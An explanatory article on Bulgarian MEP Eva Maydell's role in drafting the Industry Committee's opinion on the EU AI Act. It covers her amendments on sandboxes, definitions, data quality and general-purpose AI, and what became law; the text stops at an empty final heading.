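# Eva Maydell on the EU AI Act, innovation and European tech competitiveness

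## Who is Eva Maydell, and how much influence did she have over the AI Act?

Eva Maydell is a Bulgarian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2014. She belongs to GERB, Bulgaria's largest centre-right party, and to the European People's Party group (EPP), the centre-right group that is the largest in Parliament. She works mostly on technology and industry. In 2022 she drafted the Industry Committee's opinion on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. She was also her group's lead negotiator on the Chips Act, the 2023 law meant to strengthen Europe's semiconductor industry.

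Her influence on the AI Act came mainly through that opinion. Two other committees led Parliament's work on the law, so she was never in charge of the text. But her committee had more rights than a committee usually had when giving an opinion on another committee's file, and on some matters it could insist on its position.

### Career and offices

Maydell had experience of the European Parliament before she ran for a seat in it. According to *Eva Maydell*, her profile on the EPP Group's website, she studied international affairs and business administration in Rome, then worked for the International Development Law Organisation, UniCredit Bank and the British Embassy in Sofia, and advised a member of the Parliament. From January 2013 she coordinated GERB's delegation in the EPP.

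Bulgarian voters elected her in 2014, 2019 and 2024, and she is now in her third term. In her first term she sat on the committees for the internal market and for economic affairs. In her second she joined the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE, or the Industry Committee), where she worked on the AI Act. She was also president of European Movement International, an association that promotes European unity, from 2017 to 2023.

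The European Parliament's *Eva Maydell* page shows that she is currently a full member of the Industry Committee, a substitute on the Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee, vice-chair of the delegation for relations with the United States and a substitute on the delegation for Japan. She is also the EPP Group's vice-coordinator on the Industry Committee, which makes her deputy to the member who speaks for the group there.

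### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The basic idea is to regulate the use of AI according to how much harm it could do, and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses. Examples are social scoring, some facial recognition, and "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.
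- **High risk.** AI used in recruitment, in granting loans or in transport can fall here. Companies may sell such systems, but only if the systems meet a set of requirements.
- **Limited risk.** Chatbots and systems that generate content carry duties of transparency, such as telling users that an AI made what they are looking at.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and video games fall here, and the Act leaves them alone.

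Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses.

Most of the argument over cost concerns the high-risk level. A system can fall into this level because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. It can also do so because it is a product that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), or a component that keeps such a product safe.

The Act places the heaviest duties on the provider, the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The law firm Pillsbury lists the requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, must look for ways the software could harm people and reduce those risks. It must also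 check that the training data suit the purpose and write documentation that lets an authority verify all this. The software must log its operation, and a person must be able to oversee it. Before selling the software, the provider must show that it complies with the law, in some cases through an outside assessment body.

The AI Act sets its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, that are too vague for a company to test its product against. European technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and providers can demonstrate compliance by following them. If the standards are late, companies will have to meet the requirements without knowing exactly what would satisfy them.

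That is roughly what happened. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and the EU published it on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators said they changed it because the standards were late and the member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements. The original dates below come from Article 113 of the Act as first adopted, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces.

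| Rules | Date set in 2024 | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with a delay to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generative systems already on the market |
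| High-risk systems by listed purpose (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay therefore covers only part of the AI Act. As the law firm Steptoe points out, the amendment did not suspend any duty that already applied. But the high-risk rules are the core of the 2021 proposal, and they still do not bind anyone more than two years after the Act entered into force.

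### The special committee and the text with Axel Voss

Maydell was working on AI policy before the AI Act was proposed. In 2020 Parliament set up a special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age, known as AIDA, and that September the EPP chose her as its coordinator on the committee. Axel Voss, a German member of the same group, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and seeks a majority for it. AIDA could produce only a report and a resolution with recommendations, not legislation.

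The EPP later published that report as a booklet, the EPP Group's *Conclusions of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, with a joint contribution by Maydell and Voss. The booklet is undated, but they describe the AI Act as more or less done and mention a year in which half the world's population votes, which dates the text to about the start of 2024. It is an end-of-term retrospective written ahead of an election, and its claims of success should be read with that in mind.

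Their economic case begins with a large number. With the right support, infrastructure and training, they write, AI can raise European productivity by 11 to 37 per cent by 2035. They cite no study for the range, and a range that wide says little about what any particular rule would cost. The argument that follows does not really depend on it, though. Maydell and Voss hold that "stifling AI innovation is a risk in itself", so a legislator who adds a duty has to count the useful products that never appear as well as the harms that the duty prevents. From this they derive a list of things the EPP pushed for:

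- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test an AI system under a regulator's guidance before they market it
- exemptions for research and open-source software
- help for smaller companies
- consistency with laws already on the books

They also complain that European businesses risk falling behind while Chinese and American companies enjoy "incredible funding opportunities". Neither more nor less regulation would fix that on its own, so they ask for more investment as well.

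The other half of their case is that the EU needs allies to write the rules for AI, because authoritarian states will write them if democracies do not. They argue that the EU needs "a global standard for this technology, not just a golden one". As a modest practical step, they proposed that the EU use the definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so that Europeans and Americans would at least mean the same thing by the term. They also wanted the standards and guidelines ready before the Act came into force. The reasons the EU gave for the 2026 delay support this last point.

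Maydell and Voss say Europe must avoid social scoring and mass surveillance "at all costs", and they worry about deepfakes and biased hiring algorithms. They also say that a rulebook without enforcement is useless, so the text is not a plea for deregulation.

Maydell and Voss say that AIDA's final report included all of their points on innovation and strongly shaped Parliament's positions. The first claim may well be right. The second is harder to accept in full, because the Commission had already included sandboxes and measures for small providers in its April 2021 proposal for the Act, a year before AIDA finished. The EPP could push to strengthen those provisions, but it did not introduce them. Manfred Weber, the group's chairman, goes further in his foreword and connects the committee's work with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, months after Parliament had adopted the AIDA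 report.

### How Parliament formed its position

Both the Parliament and the Council must agree to an EU law of this kind. Parliament first works out its own position, normally by sending the proposal to one committee, which appoints a rapporteur, amends the text and passes it to the full chamber. Other committees with an interest may send opinions, which consist of amendments.

The AI Act touched so many fields that one committee was not enough. The report that European Parliament (2023) committees tabled on the Act in May 2023 includes the whole procedural record, and the steps were these:

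1. In June 2021 Parliament referred the proposal to two lead committees, Internal Market and Civil Liberties. They later worked under a joint procedure, with a single draft report and a single vote.
2. On 1 December 2021 the lead committees appointed their rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.
3. On 16 December 2021 Parliament announced that three further committees would be "associated" with the file: Industry, Culture and Legal Affairs. The committees on the environment and on transport could give only ordinary opinions.
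4. On 11 January 2022 Maydell became the Industry Committee's rapporteur. Voss held the same post for Legal Affairs.
5. The Industry Committee adopted her opinion by 61 votes to 2, with no abstentions.
6. On 11 May 2023 the lead committees adopted their joint report by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.

The full chamber settled Parliament's position in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal with the Council that December.

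Maydell's committee opinion won support from nationalists, conservatives, liberals, Social Democrats and Greens, and the only two votes against came from the Left. A majority like that gives the amendments some weight with the lead committees. It also means that the adopted opinion was a compromise and can't simply be read as her own view. Only the short justification at the front was hers alone, because the rapporteur writes it and the committee does not vote on it. There she named access to the sandboxes for small companies and start-ups as one of her biggest concerns.

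Maydell voted for the report in committee in May 2023 as a substitute member, although two other EPP members voted against it and a third abstained.

### What an associated committee could decide

An ordinary opinion gave the committee that wrote it little power over the final text. Under the rules of procedure in force at the time (European Parliament, 2023), the lead committee had to vote on the opinion's amendments but could reject them all. The committee that wrote them had no right to resubmit them to the full chamber. Its rapporteur could attend the lead committee's meetings on matters of common concern, but only as an adviser.

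Associated status, under Rule 57, added a good deal to this. The committees had to agree on a timetable. Their rapporteurs had to keep each other informed and try to agree on the texts they proposed, which gave Maydell a standing claim on the attention of Benifei and Tudorache. And the committees had to divide up the proposal between them, with different consequences for different parts:

- Where a matter fell within the Industry Committee's *exclusive* competence, the lead committees had to accept its amendments without a vote. If they refused, the Industry Committee could take the amendments straight to the full chamber.
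- Where competence was *shared*, the lead committees could reject an amendment, but the Industry Committee could then table it again before the full chamber.
- Everywhere else it could only recommend.

So Maydell's committee had something close to a veto over the lead committees on some of the text, and could table its rejected amendments again on more of it. This second chance was a privilege in 2022, but Parliament has since changed its rules to give it to most committees that deliver an opinion (European Parliament, 2025). To use these powers, Maydell first needed a majority in her own committee, where she had one vote like everybody else. The powers also bound only the lead committees. The full chamber could still reject an amendment that those committees had been obliged to accept, and the Council did not have to agree to any of the text.

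### Was she a "lead negotiator" of the Act?

Parliament and Council settle most EU laws in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. Some biographies give Maydell a leading role in these. The European Innovation Council's *Eva Maydell*, a 2026 speaker's page, describes her as "a lead negotiator" on both the Chips Act and the AI Act, and Santander's *Eva Maydell* describes her as "one of the lead negotiators". The two texts are so similar that they probably come from one source and hardly count as independent evidence.

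Her office did not entitle her to the description. Under Rule 74 of the European Parliament's rules, the rapporteur leads the negotiating team, a committee chair or vice-chair presides, and each political group may send its shadow rapporteur, the member who follows the file for that group. The rule does not mention the rapporteurs of associated committees. They had a guaranteed seat only in conciliation, a formal last attempt at agreement after two failed readings, and the AI Act did not reach that stage.

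Rule 74 sets only a minimum, however, and did not stop the team from bringing in others. Maydell may have attended some trilogues or advised the EPP's negotiators between them, but the public record does not establish whether she did. The World Economic Forum's *Eva Maydell* describes her as lead rapporteur on the AI Act in the Industry Committee, the title that the documents support.

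## What did she try to change in the AI Act, and what became law?

Maydell wanted to keep the basic design of the AI Act and give companies, especially small ones, more help complying with it. Much of what she asked for is now law, including a definition of AI shared with the OECD, an exemption for research and more support for regulatory sandboxes. But other legislators wanted most of these things too. The provisions that probably originated with her are smaller and concern benchmarks and the services that a sandbox offers.

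### Her case for proportionate rules

In the magazine article *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence?*, published about seven weeks after her draft opinion, Maydell (2022) welcomed the Commission's proposal, above all its risk-based approach. But she complained that it did too little to help companies compete "in return for the many obligations expected from them". She thought this undermined the law's legitimacy, especially for start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). She said these companies needed clearer guidelines and simpler tools, and she worried that the planned sandboxes were "too cumbersome" to be of much use.

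She also opposed banning more AI. She wrote that some people were promoting prohibition through "fear mongering", and that prohibiting technology seldom works as anticipated. She cited Frances Haugen, who had told her that transparency and clear guidelines were needed rather than bans. (The magazine calls Haugen a Wikipedia whistleblower, but Haugen leaked documents from Facebook.) This part of the article is thin, because Maydell gives no example of a ban that failed and the proposal she welcomes contains several bans, so the real disagreement was about how many there should be.

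In her draft opinion, Maydell cited the Commission's impact assessment and put the cost to an SME with a high-risk system at €9,500 to €14,500, before consultants and internal work. She asked the Commission to keep checking the costs and wanted assessment fees to reflect a company's size and market, but she did not conclude that small companies should be exempt.

### Four versions of the text

Maydell signed the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) on 3 March 2022, and it gives her reasons for many of the amendments. The committee adopted its own version on 14 June. That text, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), gives no reasons for individual amendments. Here are the main changes next to the Commission's proposal and the Act as the EU first adopted it:

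| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Maydell's draft | Committee's opinion | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software made with listed techniques | OECD definition | OECD definition, slightly reworded | Later OECD definition |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt before marketing | Exempt, if it respects fundamental rights | Exempt, except for real-world testing |
| Training data | "Free of errors and complete" | Best efforts | Best efforts | Free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
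| Measuring accuracy | No special body | New European authority | Non-binding guidance | Commission encourages benchmarks |
| SMEs' technical documentation | Standard contents | Equivalent documents allowed | No amendment | Simplified form |
| Sandboxes | Voluntary | Programme run by the Commission | Joint work programme | At least one per member state |

The Act's definition of AI decides who has to comply. The Commission's list of techniques ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistics. Maydell instead proposed the OECD's wording, which covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. She argued that companies should not have to deal with one definition inside the EU and another outside it.

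That is a good reason, but she also said that her definition was narrower and would keep out software that is not really AI. This is doubtful, because her version no longer required software to use a listed technique, so a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales might well have counted. The committee also kept her proposed definition of autonomy, which may have helped a little. The final Act covers only systems that *infer* how to generate their outputs, a phrase the OECD added when it revised its definition in November 2023.

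Maydell had asked legislators to follow any such revision, but others were also working on the definition. Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Beer, a German liberal, also proposed the "machine-based system" wording. The law firm Burges Salmon noted that the lead committees wanted to drop "human-defined" before "objectives". The final Act omits the term.

The research exemption has a similar history. The Commission's proposal applied to products once they reached the market, so research was arguably already outside it, but Maydell wanted the law to say so explicitly. In EuroTech Universities' *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023), she said that her committee had been the first to adopt such language and that the Council had made similar changes, so the exemption had support on both sides of the negotiations. A university can develop a diagnostic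 system in the laboratory without having to comply with the Act, but the exemption does not cover a trial in real-world conditions.

Her objection on training data was correct. No large data set is free of errors, and she pointed out in her draft that a legal promise of perfection could give users "a false sense of reliability". Incomplete data can also be useful. A hospital's archive of scans, for example, will contain some wrong labels and lack follow-up records for some patients, but it may still be the best data available.

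The "best efforts" wording makes the rule harder to enforce, however, because an authority that finds serious errors in the data must also show that the company did not try hard enough to avoid them. The committee also let providers rely on assurances from their data suppliers for some of the quality criteria. Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022) reported that the aim was "more realistic" requirements. The final wording is a sensible compromise, since error-free and complete data remain the target and the company has to get as close as it can.

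Maydell's benchmarking proposal was weakened on its way into law. Europe had no agreed way to measure whether a system reached the "appropriate" level of accuracy, so she proposed a common European authority, perhaps a "European Benchmarking Institute", and named France's national measurement laboratory as one model. Her committee turned this into non-binding guidance, for which the planned European AI Board would bring national measurement authorities together. Under Article 15 of the final Act, the Commission only encourages the development of benchmarks in cooperation with such bodies, and the EU did not create the institution she had asked for. Her influence is still fairly visible, because the Article 15 clause opens in nearly the same words as the committee's amendment.

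Maydell thought the minimum contents of the documentation could be "too cumbersome" for SMEs, and proposed accepting equivalent documents if the national authority approved. Her committee did not adopt this clause in its opinion. The final Act has a similar provision, which lets SMEs supply the required information in simplified form, but it can't have come from her amendment.

### Which product parts count as safety components?

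The committee also changed the definition of "safety component", which Maydell's draft had not proposed. AI inside a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of that product. In the Commission's definition, a part qualifies if it fulfils a safety function *or* if its failure endangers people or property. The committee changed "or" to "and", which would have narrowed the law quite a lot.

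A gas boiler might have two AI parts, one that cuts off the gas if the flame goes out and one that adjusts the mix of gas and air to save fuel. The flame monitor has a safety function and its failure is dangerous, so it is a safety component under both definitions. The fuel controller is meant for efficiency rather than safety, but a fault could fill the house with carbon monoxide and kill someone. It is a safety component under the definition with "or" but not under the one with "and".

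That result is hard to justify. The EU kept "or" in the 2024 Act and narrowed the definition in a different way in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a function that only assists users or optimises performance no longer faces the high-risk duties automatically if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. The fuel controller optimises performance, but its failure is dangerous, so it should still be covered.

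### The sandbox plan

The Commission had let member states decide whether to set up sandboxes. Maydell feared that this would split the single market and lead companies to shop around between countries, so in her draft the Commission would run one programme for the whole EU. Her committee preferred that member states set up the sandboxes with the Commission. Countries with experience could build on it, while the others could ask the Commission for technical help and resources. A new Annex IXa would set out the details.

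Imagine a start-up in Plovdiv with twelve employees and a program that estimates whether loan applicants will repay. This is a high-risk use. Under the committee's plan, the start-up would go through roughly these steps:

1. It takes its questions to a Digital Innovation Hub, an EU-supported advice centre, and gets non-binding guidance on whether its product conforms to the rules.
2. It applies for a sandbox under transparent and competitive criteria. As a start-up established in the EU, it has priority.
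3. It tests the program while still designing it, with tools that measure accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risks to fundamental rights. Maydell's term for this is "compliance-by-design".
4. The tests show that the program marks down people who have taken parental leave. The team must fix this at once or suspend the work until it has.
5. Before launch it gets help with standards and certification, access to testing facilities and a list of EU investors.

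Step 3 is the main benefit, because a design fault is much cheaper to correct before banks have built the software into their systems. The Commission would have launched the programme in phases, each depending on the success of the last, and checked whether it was worth the money. Later, there would have been separate sandboxes for physical products and for stand-alone software like this.

The committee added the priority for companies "established in the Union". Maydell's draft gave priority to SMEs and start-ups generally, and she wrote there that she wanted to keep markets open "rather than being protectionist". The committee also wrote in a new recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, that it was desirable to make sandboxes obligatory "as a next step", but none of its binding amendments required this.

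The final Act made AI regulatory sandboxes obligatory. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* reproduces the 2024 text, which required every member state to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2026. A state could also share a sandbox with others or join an existing one. Maydell's committee supported the idea, but it was one of seven working on the proposal, so its support isn't enough to credit her with the requirement.

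Under the final Act, the start-up applies to the Bulgarian authority and agrees a testing plan with it. It has priority if it has a registered office or a branch in the EU. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains the rest:

- Access is free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs.
- The start-up faces no administrative fines under the Act as long as it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.
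- It can later use the sandbox documents to demonstrate compliance.
- It may reuse personal data only for projects in the public interest, and loan scoring probably isn't one.

Annex IXa offered small companies neither protection from fines nor usable paperwork, which are more useful to them than a list of investors.

The EU dropped the annex and the work programme, but some of Maydell's wording survived. Article 58 of the Act directs small companies to "pre-deployment services" and "value-adding services", including testing facilities and innovation hubs. It also calls for tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining" AI systems. These phrases all appear in the annex she drafted in March 2022, and they are the best evidence that her own drafting influenced the law.

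Most of the sandboxes do not exist yet. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, found only Spain's operating. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The briefing relies on a count that the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern published in August 2025, in which five other countries were setting one up, four had said they would and 16 had announced nothing, which leaves one country unaccounted for. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, May 2026) still put the number at one. The Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's as operational a year earlier, so there may be two, depending on what counts as operational. Either number is far short of 27, and the EU has moved the deadline to August 2027.

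Marcelin blames part of the delay on the Commission, which had not adopted the detailed rules and so left each country to design its sandbox and train staff by itself. Marcelin also warns that companies might choose the least strict sandbox, which was Maydell's worry in 2022. The EU has since moved somewhat in her direction. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for small companies, but Marcelin says it is for systems the Office itself supervises, so the start-up in Plovdiv would probably still depend on Sofia. The Brussels Times reports in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) that the member states also agreed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes on 4 December 2026. These are in a recommendation, which Divissenko (2026) describes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* as non-binding.

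Her programme might have done better, since it offered resources to the countries that now lack them, but no central programme can hire a national regulator's staff. The benefits of sandboxes are also uncertain. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies that completed the UK financial regulator's sandbox raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger companies may be more likely to get in and finish, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference. If each sandbox takes a dozen systems at a time, most companies will have to comply without one.

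### Did she want to weaken the Act?

Six days after the date of Maydell's draft, the headline of Europe.Table's *AI* (2022) announced that the rapporteur "wants to weaken requirements". As a description of the draft this is largely fair. Apart from the changes on data and documentation, and a clause that kept general-purpose AI mostly outside the Act, she proposed the following:

- **Human oversight.** The people overseeing a system would have to understand it "sufficiently" rather than "fully". She argued that full understanding is not always possible.
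- **Source code.** Authorities could see it only after exhausting all other means.
- **Fines.** The maximum for breaking the data rules would fall from €30 million or 6 per cent of turnover to €20 million or 4 per cent.
- **Hiring software.** It would be high-risk only if recruitment was its "sole purpose".

The change on oversight is reasonable, because nobody fully understands a large machine-learning system. The change on hiring is much worse. Maydell wanted to distinguish software that screens CVs against generic requirements from software that decides whom to hire. That distinction makes some sense, but the phrase "sole purpose" does not capture it. The maker of a personnel package that rejects applicants and also plans holidays could have argued that the rules did not apply, because the package has two purposes.

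The committee's opinion includes none of these four changes. The committee proposed no amendments to the articles on human oversight and fines or to the list of high-risk uses, so it may have been keeping to its own field rather than rejecting her ideas one by one.

The charge fits the opinion less well, because the committee also added duties. Anyone using a listed high-risk system would have had to register every high-risk use in an EU database. A bank that bought the Plovdiv program for mortgages and then used it for car loans would have needed a second entry. Systems developed outside the EU would have needed proof that they had met the EU's obligations at every stage of development before they could enter the market. Providers would have had to design for security from the start and be open about why their data was originally collected.

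The final Act is milder on registration, which it requires only of public bodies and those acting for them. But this does little to defend Maydell, since her draft did not include the duty to register each use. She did propose some stricter rules in the draft, such as clear and explicit labels on deepfakes and competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but on balance it made the Act lighter.

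Rights groups wanted the law to go the other way. EDRi's *Civil society reacts to European Parliament AI Act draft Report* (2022) called for amendments that "centre people affected by AI systems". The groups were responding to the lead committees' draft, not Maydell's, but some of their objections also apply to her committee's opinion. The European Disability Forum's version, *Civil society and EDF reacts to European Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Act draft*, warns that standard-setting could decide questions of fundamental rights undemocratically. It also demands that companies publish the resource consumption and emissions of their AI systems.

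The committee gave them part of what they wanted. It asked the Commission to make sure that standards take account of fundamental rights and to review them before publication, though technical bodies would still have written them. It also wanted AI systems designed to use less energy, but the only energy reporting it required was on the sandboxes.

Maydell's general answer to such demands is that very strict rules have drawbacks too. In September 2023 she told Wallace and Newman (2023), in *AI investors will shun Europe if rules are so ‘perfect’ they become a burden*, that Europe should not isolate itself in pursuit of "the perfect rules". This is a fair point about paperwork, and the "free of errors" requirement shows that a strict rule can also be impossible to meet. Her answer is weaker where the rights groups are asking for protection from a specific harm. Someone wrongly rejected by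 hiring software gains little from the investment Europe attracted by leaving that software unregulated.

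## What has she argued about general-purpose AI, and about applying the Act since 2024?

In 2022 Maydell wanted to keep the developers of general-purpose AI almost entirely outside the AI Act, but by the summer of 2023 she supported binding duties for them. Her view of how to regulate changed less. She wanted the law to state general principles and the authorities to guide companies in applying them. That approach ran into trouble after 2024 because much of the guidance came late.

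### The 2022 draft

The Commission's 2021 proposal depended heavily on an AI system's "intended purpose", the use for which its provider designed it. Unlike software that ranks job applicants, a large language model doesn't really have one, because the same model can translate a menu, summarise a contract or rank applicants. Its developer may never learn which of these a customer wants to do.

In the draft opinion that the European Parliament published in March 2022, Maydell proposed that selling a general-purpose system should not in itself bring the system under the Act. Whoever put it to a regulated use, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Open-source systems would follow the same rule. She argued that a developer can't meet requirements on risks, data and oversight that depend on a purpose the system lacks. The Council's Slovenian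 presidency had proposed a very similar article in November 2021.

Her draft left the original developer with two jobs: to register the system in an EU database, so that the public could see what was in use, and to lend technical expertise to the companies building on it. The proposed article said that developers "shall" help these companies, but Maydell wrote in her justification that she "does not go as far as to mandate such an exchange". If a supplier refused to answer a start-up's questions, the start-up could not have been sure that it had any right to an answer.

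Imagine a start-up in Varna that builds a program for ranking job applicants on top of an American company's proprietary language model, and sells it to an employer in Sofia. The program does nothing else, so it would be high-risk even under Maydell's narrow wording for hiring software. The work would divide as follows, with the final Act alongside:

| Task | Maydell's draft, 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
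| Explain the model's abilities and limits to the start-up | Model's developer, perhaps only if willing | Model's developer |
| Register the model | Model's developer | No general duty, but developers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission |
| Publish a summary of the model's training data | Nobody | Model's developer |
| Reduce the hiring program's risks, document it and show that it complies | Start-up | Start-up, from December 2027 |
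| Assign competent people to oversee the program | Employer | Employer, from December 2027 |

The objection to her draft is that it makes small companies answer for faults they can't see or repair. Suppose the model marks down applicants who went to school abroad. The start-up may discover this by testing, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and it may not know when the developer changes something. It can correct the scores afterwards or find another supplier. If neither works, it has to withdraw its product, while the developer keeps selling the model to other customers. Maydell saw the problem and wrote that the burden should not fall "solely on SMEs and start-ups", but voluntary help is a weak remedy.

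There is also a good case for regulating uses. The start-up decides what counts as a strong applicant, and the employer decides whether a person checks the ranking. The American developer controls neither decision and can't test its model for every job in Europe. Most of its customers probably use the model for something harmless.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different duties. The start-up should be responsible for the ranking, and the developer for defects that only it can fix, especially since fixing the model once would help every company that uses it. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* proposed something similar, with tiered obligations for developers and waivers for small companies or non-profits that release open-source models.

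The EU has not settled the separate question of compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed with Brando Benifei the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

Elsewhere in the draft, Maydell wanted the Commission to consider a system's "general capabilities and functionalities", whatever its purpose, when deciding whether to add to the list of high-risk uses. This could only have lengthened the list, and would not have placed any duty on the developer of a very capable model.

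The opinion her committee adopted in June 2022 contains none of her clauses on general-purpose AI. The committee gave no reason for leaving them out, so it is unclear whether its members disagreed with her.

### Her change of position in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and Parliament then wrote a new article on foundation models, the large models that companies build other products on. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* explains that developers would have had to register their models in an EU database before release. Developers of generative systems would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. Parliament's article also included duties to assess and reduce risks. Maydell supported the report containing the article in committee.

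She defended the new text in her interview with EuroTech Universities that July. She argued that legislators should rely on general tools such as data checks, risk assessments and transparency, rather than play "whack-a-mole" or chase the "next big thing". She thought Parliament had struck a good balance and wanted to keep its approach in the negotiations with the Council.

An article written for foundation models a few months after ChatGPT appeared looks a bit like whack-a-mole. Her defence is that it applied existing tools to a new target. That is reasonable, but it implies that her 2022 draft had left out an important target. She said in the interview that legislators had not seen many of the recent breakthroughs when the Commission made its proposal. The same was true when she wrote her draft, and she was sensible to change her mind.

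### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Maydell told EuroTech Universities that she sympathised with some of the concerns but found the letter "too alarmist". She also thought the pause was unrealistic, asking "How would it be enforced? By who?" She preferred to reduce risks while development continued. But she saw merit in the call for reflection, and wanted industry, academics and civil society to discuss the technology together.

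Her point about enforcement was strong in 2023, since a European moratorium would not have stopped training in California. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but it did not explain how governments would check compliance or what would happen if one country refused.

Still, a pause could be a good idea even if it is hard to enforce. Training the largest models is also easier to monitor than most software development, because it takes huge numbers of chips. The EU relies on this in the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole Union, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers have to report when they reach that figure. Companies can also pause voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November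 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But this was a short delay by one company, whose competitors did not have to follow, while the letter's signatories wanted a collective halt.

The charge of alarmism is less persuasive, because Maydell gave no argument for it. She said that progress could be safe and transparent, but the signatories doubted that safety methods were keeping up with the models. She also objected to "complete pauses in technological development", which is much broader than what they asked for. Someone can support continuing most AI research and still want a few laboratories to wait before training an even more powerful model.

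### The dispute over foundation models

Parliament's text met serious resistance in the autumn. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed three tiers of rules. All foundation models would have some transparency duties, and very capable ones would have more.

The talks broke down on 9 November. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* describes a Council working group meeting where some participants opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Germany, France and Italy had reversed their position under pressure from their national AI companies.

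Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the law. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. By 1 December, Parliament favoured requirements, the Commission favoured two tiers and the Council was divided, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models.

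It is unclear whether Maydell publicly took a side that autumn. The joint paper's reasoning resembles her 2022 draft, but by July she had moved away from that draft and was defending Parliament's text, so it is unsafe to assume she supported the three governments. The July interview remains the best evidence of her view.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the final Act has two tiers:

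- **All general-purpose models.** Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers need not supply most of the documentation.
- **Models with systemic risk.** Their developers must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The exemption for open-source models does not apply to them.

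This is much closer to what Maydell supported in July 2023 than to what she drafted in 2022. It is narrower than Parliament's text, because only developers in the upper tier have to assess and reduce risks. The three governments also got part of what they wanted, since developers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the duties are legally binding. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

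Part of her earlier rule also remains in the Act. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The start-up in Varna therefore keeps the duties her draft gave it, but now has a right to information about the model.

Before the European elections of June 2024, Maydell said in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI could be a game changer for strengthening Europe's security* that the negotiators had deliberately left room for targeted amendments on systemic risk. So she accepts that the rules for the most powerful models may need to change. She did not say what evidence would justify a change or whether it should make the rules stricter.

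### Principles first, guidance later

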